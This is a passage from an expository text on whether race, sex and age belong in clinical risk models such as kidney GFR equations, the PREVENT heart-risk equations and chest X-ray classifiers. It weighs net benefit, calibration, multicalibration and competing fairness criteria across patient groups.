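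estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The man in the example now gets an estimate of 19.2 regardless of his race, and any 50-year-old man reaches the transplant cut-off at a creatinine of about 3.56. The new line runs between the two old ones, so estimates fall for Black patients and rise for everyone else.

The consortium tested the options on 4,050 people with directly measured GFR, 579 of them Black. In the table, the error is the median difference between estimated and measured GFR, and the percentages are the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

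| Equation | Black participants: error | Within 30% | Other participants: error | Within 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 85.1% | 0.5 too high | 89.5% |
| 2009, race factor dropped | 7.1 too low | 86.4% | 0.5 too high | 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 87.2% | 3.9 too high | 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 90.5% | 2.9 too high | 90.8% |

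For Black participants, the 2021 creatinine equation replaced an overestimate with an underestimate of about the same size. For everyone else, it turned a nearly unbiased estimate into one that was 3.9 too high, and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value fell by three percentage points. The new equation divided the error between the groups but left a gap of 7.6 before rounding, exactly as large as when the consortium dropped the race factor without fitting a new equation. When the consortium varied the proportion of Black people in the data used for fitting, the error moved from one group to the other but the gap stayed the same.

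These errors come from people whose kidneys mostly worked much better than a transplant candidate's, so they are not a valid correction to a result of 19.2. Their direction matters more than their size. Underestimating kidney function brings earlier diagnosis and referral, but can also lead doctors to withhold drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Overestimating it does the reverse. By the critics' third test, erring towards earlier care is the better mistake for Black patients, who already have higher rates of kidney failure.

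Two American kidney organisations set up a joint task force on the question in July 2020. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that after ten months the task force recommended that every laboratory in the country adopt the 2021 equation immediately. The European laboratory medicine federation, however, still supports the 2009 equation without the factor for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*. The man in the example would therefore get a result of 18.0 from a European laboratory that follows this advice and 19.2 from an American one.

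### Measuring the cause instead

As the last row of the table suggests, a better solution is to measure something that makes race unnecessary. Hsu and colleagues compared several candidates, fitting equations on two-thirds of their participants and testing them on the rest. For Black participants, an equation with creatinine, age and sex alone gave estimates that were 4.0 too low, and only 31% of the estimates fell within 10% of the measured value. Adding race cut the error to 1.1 and raised that share to 42%.

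*Genetic ancestry* worked as well as race, with an error of 1.3 and the same 42%. It also avoids forcing people into two categories. But every patient would need a genetic test, which costs money, raises privacy concerns and may reinforce the belief that race is biological. The result also doesn't prove a genetic cause, since ancestry correlates with race and therefore with all the social factors linked to race. Testing for one relevant gene is easier to justify. For example, the index that rates donated kidneys gave lower ratings to those from Black donors, and some researchers proposed testing donors for variants of the gene APOL1 instead.

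Body measurements explained less of the difference between Black and other participants than expected if differences in muscle accounted for it. When Hsu and colleagues added height, body composition and the amount of creatinine in a full day's urine, the unexplained difference shrank from 12.8% to 8.7%. Clinics also rarely have most of these measurements.

Measuring cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter, solved most of the problem. Blood levels of cystatin C did not differ by race once the researchers accounted for age, sex and measured GFR. An equation using cystatin C, age and sex had an error of only 0.3 in Black participants and put 41% of estimates within 10% of measured GFR. Adding race or ancestry did not meaningfully improve it. Hsu and colleagues therefore opposed removing race from creatinine equations but favoured changing the test. Laboratories would have to pay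 for the new test and standardise it, though the researchers expected the price to fall as more laboratories adopted it. The task force also wanted routine use of cystatin C, according to *Performance of Nuclear Magnetic Resonance-Based Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*.

A developer who wants to replace race in this way needs data that contain the new measurement, the outcome and race for the same people. Such data are scarce. Hsu and colleagues knew of no other study with all the measurements they needed, so they could not check their equations on an independent group. Developers train most hospital models on records of routine care, where results of tests that doctors seldom order are missing for most patients.

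### The PREVENT heart-risk equations

No single blood test can replace race in predicting heart disease. The older American equations, from 2013, had separate formulas for Black and White women and men. Their developers had data on 20,338 White people but only 4,288 Black people. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* explains that the formulas for White patients were used for everyone else and overestimated risk for Asian and Hispanic people.

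The American Heart Association replaced them with PREVENT, which estimates the chance of a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure over 10 or 30 years. *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The working group used new data, much of it from electronic health records, and built one formula for women and one for men, aged 30 to 79. The inputs are age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes, treatment with blood pressure drugs or statins, and estimated GFR. The equations also account for the chance that a person will die of something else first. The developers used records of 6.6 million adults and kept half of these, from 21 separate datasets, for testing (*Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*).

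The association left out race because it considered race a social factor, not a biological variable, and so not a valid predictor of risk. Its statement, quoted in AJMC's *Change is Coming*, also acknowledges clear racial differences in heart disease. The association's conclusion does not follow, because a social category can predict illness well if people in it live in worse conditions. Vyas and colleagues make a better argument, that a formula should contain the conditions themselves.

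PREVENT partly does this. A clinician can add a social deprivation index, which combines measures such as poverty, education and unemployment for the patient's zip code. This requires only an address. But the index describes a neighbourhood, so a wealthy person in a poor area gets the same value as everyone around them, and the objection to applying a group average to an individual still applies. The index is also optional, and without it the estimate includes no direct information about social conditions. About 80% of the people in the PREVENT data were White, and the developers had deprivation scores for only some of them, according to *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*. Better individual data on income, housing or work would require hospitals to ask patients and record the answers consistently.

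### Leaving race out of the formula, the record or the audit

Vyas and colleagues argue only that race should not be an input to clinical formulas, and they allow exceptions. People often confuse this with the claims that hospitals should not collect data on race and that nobody should use it to audit a model. Vyas and colleagues write that "we do not believe that physicians should ignore race", since doing so would hide the effects of racism. They want researchers to keep using race to describe who is ill and who gets care, but object to using it to direct a patient's care.

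Others who share this view make a similar distinction. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, reject "race-based" medicine, which treats race as a proxy for biology, but recommend a "race-aware" approach that considers racism and social conditions. Runquist gives hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to retain race or ancestry in a model. The American Heart Association removed race from its equations, then used recorded race to check that they worked in different groups.

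Such checks require data on race. CKD-EPI could measure how much accuracy its 2021 equation lost in each group only because it knew participants' race. Researchers likewise needed the hospital's records of race to discover the bias in the care-management algorithm. Removing race from a model with hundreds of inputs makes auditing more important, since the other inputs may contain much of the same information.

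In July 2025 Medicare, the American public insurance programme, dropped race and ethnicity from several forms, including the one that clinics complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. Medicare had used this information to rate dialysis centres by their patients' death rates. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation of the ratings without it, using data on 6,895 centres from 2017 to 2020. In the simulation, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, and about 15% of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one.

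No patient's care had changed. The formula must have set a lower expected death rate for many of these patients when it included race, so the same number of deaths looked worse. The simulation cannot show which ratings are fairer, and it is about rating clinics, where the argument about race terms may lead to a different conclusion. A developer who removes race from one formula can still compare the results by race and reverse the decision, but nobody can make that comparison for new patients once the forms stop recording race.

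### Sex and age

The 2021 kidney equation still uses sex and age, and PREVENT has separate formulas for women and men. The usual defence of keeping these inputs is that sex and age are biological variables while race is a social and political one, as *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* states. In the kidney equations, though, all three serve the same purpose. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* describes age, sex, weight, height and race as surrogates for muscle mass.

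The adjustment for sex is also larger than it first appears. Vyas and colleagues compare the 2009 race factor of 1.159 with a factor of only 1.018 for women, but most of the sex adjustment comes from the formula's reference level of creatinine, which is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. At the same age and a creatinine above 0.9, a woman's result is about 25% lower than a man's. The same is true of the 2021 equation, which would give a 50-year-old woman with a creatinine of 3.68 a result of 14.4, and a man of the same age and creatinine 19.2.

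Two of the three questions that Vyas and colleagues ask are easier to answer for sex and age. The mechanism is plausible, because women have less muscle than men on average and people lose muscle with age. Age is also recorded far more consistently than race. The objection to group averages still applies, since a muscular woman and a frail man both get misleading results. *Kidney function estimation equations* criticises the 2009 equation for assuming that creatinine and GFR have the same relationship from the age of 18 onwards. A better test helps here too, because being female lowers the result by about 7% in CKD-EPI's equation for cystatin C alone, instead of 25%.

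Past inequality can also affect a sex term. If doctors miss heart disease in women more often than in men, a separate formula for women will underestimate their risk, and the remedy is to correct the recorded diagnoses used as the label. If sex were dropped as an input, men and women with the same remaining inputs would get the same estimate, which would be wrong for both if their true risks differ.

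## The view that a model should give accurate risks and real benefit in every group

Leaving race out of a formula can also harm patients. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* illustrates this with screening for type 2 diabetes, using survey data on 18,000 American adults. By one estimate, screening is worth the time and money for people whose chance of having diabetes is above 1.5%. A model that uses only age and body mass index gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with an index of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, too low for a test, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that predicted risk have diabetes. The same model gives a 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, although only 1.3% of such patients have the disease. Because of errors like these, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients have one that isn't worth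 the time and money. A model that also uses race and ethnicity avoids both errors.

Some researchers conclude that a fair model gives accurate risks in every group and leaves each group better off than it would be without the model. Whether a patient should have a test, a drug or an operation depends on the patient's risk, so a model that gets a group's risks wrong will lead to the wrong treatment for some patients in that group. On this view, a sensitive attribute stays among the inputs if it improves the predictions. Sensitivity may then differ between groups, as it does between the invented groups A and B.

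*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) points out that every model applies group averages to individuals, whether or not it includes race. It adds that leaving out race often harms minorities most, because the predictions then mainly reflect outcomes in the majority. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports that developers of cancer models share this worry.

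More accurate risk estimates may still benefit patients only slightly. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found that including race made diabetes models much more accurate but only modestly more useful, since most people got the same recommendation with or without it.

### Treatment choices and rationing

Paulus and Kent limit their argument to decisions in which the doctor and the patient want the same thing. They call the predictions used in these decisions *non-polar*. For example, a patient deciding whether to take a statin to lower cholesterol gains nothing from a risk estimate that is too high or too low. A prediction is *polar* when one end of the scale is always better for the person being assessed. Someone who needs a donor organ wants a high score, while a parent being screened by a hospital for risk of child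 abuse wants a low one.

Paulus and Kent doubt that greater accuracy justifies using race when patients compete for a scarce treatment. They compare this to a bank that already knows applicants' income and credit history and adds race to improve its forecasts, which they consider unethical however much money it saves. Instead, they write, a hospital can restrict the inputs to well-established causes of the outcome or adjust the results to bring groups closer together, though nobody agrees on how close they should be. Decisions about scarce treatments are hard to separate from other decisions when both use the same score. Doctors use estimated kidney function to choose drug doses, where accuracy is all that matters to the patient, and also to decide who joins the transplant list.

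### When one group's records are less reliable

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give a reason for keeping race that does not assume any biological difference. A person whose parent, brother or sister had bowel cancer is at higher risk of it, so doctors ask about family history. But a record may show no family history because the doctor never asked or the patient didn't know. Earlier studies found that White patients' family histories were better known and better documented.

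Suppose, for example, that 20% of people in each of two equally large groups have an affected relative, and that this raises their risk from 2% to 10%. In the first group, doctors record every family history, so people without a recorded history have a risk of 2%. In the second group, doctors record only half. Of every 1,000 people in this group, 900 have no recorded history, but 100 of those 900 have an affected relative, so the average risk among the 900 is 2.9%. A model that ignores group membership gives everyone without a recorded history a risk of 2.5%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. A model that uses group membership can give the correct risks of 2% for the first group and 2.9% for the second.

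Zink and colleagues tested the idea on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, of whom 69% were Black and the rest White. Most had joined the study through community health centres in the south-eastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of bowel cancer (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% versus 4.4%). Yet a slightly higher share of them developed the disease within ten years (1.5% versus 1.3%).

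The researchers measured the effect of family history with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of cancer in people who reported an affected relative with the odds in everyone else. The odds ratio was 1.74 for White participants but 0.98 for Black participants, so a reported family history did not help predict a Black participant's risk. A model without race applied a single odds ratio of 1.26 to everyone. A second model included race and let the effect of family history differ between groups, which gave odds ratios of 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants.

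The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The model with race was better calibrated for both groups, and it raised the share of Black people among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Removing race could therefore have meant fewer screening invitations for Black people, although critics of race terms often fear that such terms will deny care to Black patients. Including race barely improved ranking, with the AUROC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611, and neither model separated future cases from other people well.

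The study gives stronger evidence that race improved the predictions than that less reliable family histories explain why. If Black participants had affected relatives as often as White participants but failed to report some of them, under 3% of those with no reported history would really have one, which would lower the odds ratio for family history only from 1.74 to about 1.71. So some reported histories must also have been wrong, or family history must have mattered less for another reason. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may play a part, and they got similar results when they coded the answers differently. Their second model also gave Black participants without a reported history 1.38 times the odds of similar White participants, which they attribute partly to less screening and poorer access to care. The rise to 74.4% therefore reflects this general difference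 as well as the correction for unreliable histories.

Health records have the same weakness as these survey answers. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients and found that the availability and detail of family history differed by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language. Software that relies on family history may overlook patients whom the health system already serves badly.

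### How net benefit weighs missed cases against false alarms

Better risk estimates matter only if they lead to better decisions, and net benefit is the usual measure of that. It relies on the fact that a decision threshold implies a judgement about harms. Suppose that a hospital flags everyone whose risk is above 20%. For a patient at exactly 20%, it must regard flagging and not flagging as equally good. Among five such patients, one will have the outcome and four will not. If flagging all five does no net good or harm, the benefit to the one patient must equal the harm to the other four. A false positive therefore costs a quarter as much as a true positive is worth. At any threshold *t*, the cost is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), so:

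net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)) ÷ number of patients

In group A, the model produces 175 true positives and 325 false positives among 1,000 patients. Its net benefit is (175 − 325 × 0.25) ÷ 1,000, or 0.094, which is equivalent to finding 94 cases per 1,000 patients with no false positives. In group B, the net benefit is (70 − 130 × 0.25) ÷ 1,000, or 0.038. The table compares the model with other ways of choosing whom to flag.

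| Who gets flagged | Net benefit in A | Net benefit in B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0 | −0.113 |
| Patients above 20% on the model | 0.094 | 0.038 |
| Exactly the patients who will have the outcome | 0.200 | 0.110 |

The lower figure in B is not necessarily unfair. B has fewer cases to find, so even a perfect model would achieve only 0.110 there. Every flagged patient in either group has a 35% risk, so each has the same expected gain of 0.35 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 0.19 of a true positive. Group A has 500 such patients and B has 200, which accounts for the whole difference. Flagging B's low band as well would not help B, because the false alarms would outweigh the extra cases.

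Comparing two models within the same group is more useful. Adding the blood test described earlier, which splits B's low band into patients at 26% and 2% risk, would raise net benefit in B from 0.038 to 0.045. If the hospital had those results and the developers ignored them, patients in B would have good reason to complain, whatever the net benefit in A.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, derive a rule for setting thresholds. If a true positive does the same good in every group, and a false positive the same harm, then flagging patients starts to be beneficial at the same level of risk in every group. A model that is calibrated in every group should therefore have one threshold for everyone. If the model is miscalibrated in one group, a single threshold treats that group differently. For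 instance, patients in that group who score 20% might have a true risk of 30%, so with a threshold of 20%, some who score just below it would miss treatment they should have. The rule also assumes that the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold. If a treatment works better in one group or harms it more, the groups need different thresholds.

### Which group is better off

Net benefit measures what a model adds, so it is a poor guide to which group is doing better. A hospital that treats nobody scores zero in every group, although the group with the most disease suffers most from its inaction. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct for this by starting from the share of each group who do not have the outcome:

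subgroup net benefit = share without the outcome + λ × net benefit

Here λ (lambda) is the treatment's effectiveness, usually the proportion by which it reduces risk. The whole expression equals 1 when the group is free of the disease or its effects, and 0 when everyone has the outcome and nobody gets treatment. If treatment halves risk, group A scores 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.094 = 0.847, and group B scores 0.909. Group A gains more from the model, which narrows the gap from 0.090 to 0.062, but group A is still worse off because it has more disease.

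Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied this to data from UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British volunteers. Their first model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer people above a 15% risk to a programme of diet and exercise. They set λ to 0.58, based on a trial of such a programme. The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people when the model's inputs include ethnicity.

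| Ethnic group | No programme | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

With ethnicity in the model, every group gained, and the gap between White and Asian people shrank by 48 units. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian people and gave them 32 fewer units of benefit, a loss of more than half their gain. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 units, but only by making both groups worse off, so a hospital that looked only at the gap might have mistaken this for a modest improvement.

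The second model selected people for lung cancer scans, and including deprivation, the sensitive attribute, made no difference. Without screening, the most deprived fifth of people scored 9,933 and the least deprived fifth 9,975. A model that used deprivation as an input raised these scores to 9,938 and 9,976, and a model without it did equally well. Age, smoking and the other inputs presumably provided the same information.

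The results depend on who took part and on what the researchers assumed. Over 94% of the people in the diabetes data were White, so the figures for other groups are less certain. Only 5.4% of the people invited to UK Biobank joined. The calculation assumed that the diabetes programme works equally well in every ethnic group.

The choice is harder when scans are scarce. If a health service could scan only 3% of people, it could set a lower threshold for the most deprived fifth and a higher one for everyone else. Across the best available policies, the total benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000 people, but the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues leave it to decision makers to choose between these policies or pay for more scans.

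Race as an input also matters more when treatment is scarce. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, imagined that only the quarter of people at highest risk of cardiovascular disease could have statins. Including race in the model would then raise net benefit among Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533 without it. Without rationing, including race raised net benefit by no more than 17 per 10,000 in any group for any of the three diseases studied. The calculation assumes that the model with race is accurate. Kent was one of the researchers, and the result is awkward for the argument he and Paulus made earlier, because they are most reluctant to use race in the decisions where it is most useful.

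### Ways to correct the risks in one group

When a model's risks are wrong in one group, the simplest correction is a *group term*, which multiplies the odds of everyone in the group by the same factor, such as the 1.38 in the bowel cancer model. An *interaction* lets one input count for more or less in a particular group, as family history does in that model. Interactions require many cases in each group, which developers often lack. *Adapting the BOADICEA breast and ovarian cancer risk models* describes a revision for the United Kingdom's ethnic groups. The developers assumed that lifestyle and reproductive factors multiply risk equally in every group, and adjusted for how common those factors are.

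*Separate models* go further and let every input count differently in each group, as the 2013 heart equations did for Black and White women and men. However, each model learns from fewer patients. Pfohl and colleagues compared the two approaches on insurance records of 5.8 million Americans, predicting heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease over ten years. A single model trained on everyone usually ranked patients best within each group, although separate models were sometimes better calibrated. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than the single model. But they had complete outcomes for only about one patient in five and had to weight these patients to represent the rest.

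In their diabetes study, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tried a compromise between one model and many. They trained a model for each ethnic group that also learned from the most similar people in other groups. These models did about as well as a single model with ethnicity as an input.

A hospital that cannot retrain a supplier's model can still *recalibrate* its scores. The usual method fits a line within each group:

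log-odds of corrected risk = *a* + *b* × log-odds of original risk

The intercept *a* raises or lowers everyone's risk. If a group's true odds are twice the predicted odds, changing *a* alone turns a 5% risk into 9.5% and a 10% risk into 18.2%. The slope *b* should be 1. A value below 1 means the original score exaggerates the differences between patients, so high risks are too high and low risks too low. As long as *b* is positive, recalibration does not change the order of patients within the group.

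The calibration of heart-risk scores can vary greatly with age. Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022) tested two established scores on millions of American health records and on UK Biobank in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*. In the largest dataset, a score for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) had a calibration slope of 1.22 at ages 45 to 54 but 0.42 at ages 85 to 90. The 2013 heart equations had a slope of 0.58 for White women in their forties and 0.47 for those in their seventies, with better values in between. A hospital that checked calibration only by race would miss these differences.

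Recalibration often helps. In a New York health system, it improved a malnutrition model's calibration across patient subgroups, and correcting the intercept and slope generally worked better than correcting the average alone (*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*). *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* reports that recalibration also corrected the systematic errors of four diabetes models in African and European populations. But the correction does not always carry over to new patients. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, a recalibrated version of the 2013 equations did well in one group of Singaporeans but misjudged risk for Chinese people and Malay women in another.

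*Against reflexive recalibration* objects that researchers often adjust risk scores without asking why they were wrong. For example, if a model appears to overestimate risk in a group because doctors miss many of its cases, recalibration will lower the scores of people who are ill.

### Multicalibration

Correcting a model for each race and each sex can still leave it wrong for combinations of the two. For example, a model might give everyone a 20% risk when the true risk is 30% for Black women and White men and 10% for Black men and White women. If the four groups are equally large, the model is calibrated for women, men, Black patients and White patients, but it is wrong by ten percentage points for every person.

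*Multicalibration* deals with this by checking many overlapping groups at once. The developer lists the groups, such as women, Asian patients and Asian women, and divides each into bands of predicted risk. The algorithm looks for a band in which the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than a set tolerance, and moves the predictions in that band towards the observed figure. This may make the predictions less accurate for another group that shares some of the same patients, so the algorithm repeats the process until every band is within the tolerance. It skips very small bands, where the observed frequency could be mostly chance. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* used the method to match predictions to published death rates by age and sex, and reports that it can handle hundreds of groups.

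In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025), Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues tested multicalibration on the records of two Boston emergency departments. Their models predicted which patients the hospital would admit, so that staff could find beds sooner. The first dataset had 160,016 adult visits and the second had 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. They split each dataset in half 100 times, training on one half and testing on the other. The table gives the average calibration error across combinations of race, ethnicity and gender.

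| Correction | Adult hospital | Children's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Race, ethnicity and gender separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Combinations of them | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Correcting for combinations worked best, and the AUROC changed by no more than 0.01. But the remaining errors were several times larger than the researchers' tolerance of 0.01. The algorithm met its target on the training data, but part of the improvement did not carry over to new patients.

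A larger test used heart and fracture scores, with over a million patients for each, and defined groups by age, sex, ethnicity, income and immigration history. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes that its results were not validated outside the population that supplied the data.

### Accuracy against a biased record

The Boston study also illustrates the main objection to this view. The adult hospital admitted patients after 39% of visits by White people and 14% of visits by Black people. Some of the difference may reflect how ill the patients were, and some may reflect doctors' decisions. The cause does not matter for planning beds, because the hospital needs to know whom it will admit. But if the hospital used the model to judge who needs a bed, even perfectly calibrated predictions would reproduce any bias in the doctors' decisions.

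Including race can make such a bias worse. In the earlier example of unequal diagnosis, where 20% of each group were ill, a model that predicted the record perfectly gave the groups average risks of 18% and 10%. If the groups are equally large, a model that ignores group membership gives both 14%. The model that uses group membership predicts the record better, but its average risk for the group that doctors diagnose less often is further from the true 20%. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* reports that a diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses alone underestimated risk in every group, and most severely in Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race and ethnicity were inputs.

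Net benefit does not detect undiagnosed cases either, because it is also calculated from the recorded outcome. Suppose again that group B has 90 undiagnosed cases, all among the 400 people in its low band who seldom see a doctor. The original model's net benefit is still 0.038, since the formula counts only flagged patients. A model that also flagged those 400 people would have a true net benefit of 0.075. But a hospital that tested it against the record would count only 20 cases among the 400, calculate a net benefit of −0.038 and wrongly conclude that the model did harm.

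Supporters of this view accept the point and say the remedy is a better label. Pfohl and colleagues assume that hospitals record outcomes equally well in every group. Where that is false, they recommend checking calibration against an outcome without the same fault, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic illness. The diabetes researchers could do this because everyone in their survey had a blood test. Zink and colleagues warn that a race term may not help a model trained on a biased label. If cost is the only label available, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* suggests leaving out demographic details and past costs, because among equally ill people these mostly reflect access to care.

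The case for keeping race in a model therefore depends on how well the label records illness in each group. The data alone may not show this, so someone has to know how the outcomes were recorded, as Paulus and Kent point out. The label can be misleading even when the outcome is death. Suppose a model learns to predict death in intensive care from many hospitals, some of which give poorer care or stop treatment sooner. It will give higher risks to the kinds of patients those hospitals see, and doctors who rely on it may then stop treating such patients earlier, which adds more deaths to the data. The outcome that matters is whether a patient would survive with good care, and the records don't contain this for patients who did not get good care.

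## The view that error rates should be equal across groups

A model can estimate risk accurately and still miss a larger share of ill patients in one group than in another. The invented model's estimates are exactly right, but it misses 12.5% of cases in group A and 36.4% in group B. People who judge a model by its accuracy and net benefit can accept this gap. But patients with the same dangerous infection are equally ill in both groups, and a late diagnosis does them equal harm. Some researchers conclude that equally ill people should have the same chance of being found, whatever their group.

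The argument for equal error rates is strongest when delayed treatment can be fatal. *KAISEN*, a paper on methods for auditing fairness (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), cites a study of septic shock in which each hour's delay before effective antibiotics lowered survival by about 7.6%. If a sepsis alert misses more cases in one group, delayed treatment puts that group at a risk of death that extra false alarms would not create.

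*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) formalized this idea. In its credit score example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The medical equivalent is that patients who need treatment should have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group.

Hardt and colleagues also argued that requiring equal error rates gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. When a lender knows little about one group, wrong decisions harm members of that group. The rule shifts the burden to the lender, whose overall results suffer until it learns to predict that group better. The same rule would give a hospital a reason to pay for the blood test in the earlier example, which almost closes the gap in sensitivity.

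Critics reply that a hospital can act only on risk, because nobody knows yet who will turn out to be ill. They add that the hypothetical model treats patients with the same risk alike. This reply is weaker if patients in group B look low-risk only because the hospital orders fewer tests for them or measures the wrong things.

### Four definitions of equality

Researchers have defined several criteria for equality. Each formula in the table compares a probability in group A with the same probability in group B.

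| Criterion | Requirement | Invented model (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(flag, given A) = P(flag, given B) | 50%, 20% |
| Equal opportunity | P(flag, given outcome and A) = P(flag, given outcome and B) | 87.5%, 63.6% |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and P(flag, given no outcome and A) = P(flag, given no outcome and B) | 87.5%, 63.6% and 40.6%, 14.6% |
| Predictive parity | P(outcome, given flag and A) = P(outcome, given flag and B) | 35%, 35% |

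*Demographic parity* is a natural demand when a hospital allocates a scarce resource and people distrust the record of who needs it. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* gives the example of kidney transplants, which a fair model would distribute proportionally among patient groups. Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity as a general rule. A hospital could satisfy it by choosing patients carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Demographic parity would also rule out a perfect model, which in the invented example would flag 20% of group A and 11% of group B.

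*Equal opportunity* means equal sensitivity across groups. It suits decisions in which a missed case does much more harm than a false alarm. For example, a high readmission score before discharge can lead to home nursing and an early appointment. Roy and colleagues argue that the missed-case rate matters most here, because a missed patient gets no extra support, while a false alarm mainly wastes staff time.

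*Equalised odds* is the natural requirement when missed cases and false alarms both do serious harm. A model that predicts death in hospital can miss a patient who needs intensive care, and a false alarm may lead doctors to raise end-of-life decisions with the family of someone who would have survived. *Predictive parity* matters when a flag leads to an unpleasant procedure such as a biopsy, because patients might reasonably expect the biopsy to be equally likely to find cancer in every group.

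All these criteria use only the flags, the outcomes and the groups. Hardt and colleagues proved that such criteria cannot distinguish between some very different models. Suppose that one model adds points for race to a blood result, while another uses only blood pressure, which directly affects the outcome and is higher in one group. The two models can produce the same pattern of scores and outcomes. If they do, both will meet any such criterion or both will fail it, although many people would object only to the first model.

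### The chest X-ray study

The best-known medical study of unequal missed-case rates used images instead of risk scores. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on 707,626 chest X-rays of 129,819 patients from three American hospitals, using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The models learned to recognise various diseases and to label an image "no finding" when it showed none of them. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of images with disease that a model labelled "no finding".

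Only the Boston data included race and insurance. In that dataset, the rate of missed disease was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The Stanford data also showed more missed disease in women and younger people. In the third dataset, from a research hospital, the rate was highest for men and people over 80, though very few images came from people over 80.

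Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were selectively labelling these patients healthy, since a model that was simply less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. But the invented model also has more missed cases and fewer false alarms in B, even though its risk estimates are right.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the study had used one threshold for everyone, which will produce unequal error rates when disease is more common in some groups than in others. In the Stanford data, 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, made a separate criticism.

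Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the labels. If doctors had overlooked disease in some groups, a model that learned to overlook it too might appear fair on the test images, while one that correctly found the disease might appear biased.

Some of the original researchers later checked the labels in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022). A radiologist read 1,200 Boston reports that the software had marked "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of those labels. The labels' accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was worst for people over 80. The software's mistakes therefore probably do not explain the racial gap, though the radiologists who wrote the reports may have missed disease unequally. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference between Black and White patients in AUROC or calibration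 error, even though the model missed more disease in Black patients at a common threshold. One would expect this pattern if the gap came mainly from different distributions of risk.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues anticipated the point about prevalence. They wrote that equal underdiagnosis rates are still desirable when disease is less common in one group, because that group's members are at a disadvantage if the model misses their disease more often. So the dispute is partly about values, and better data would not settle it.

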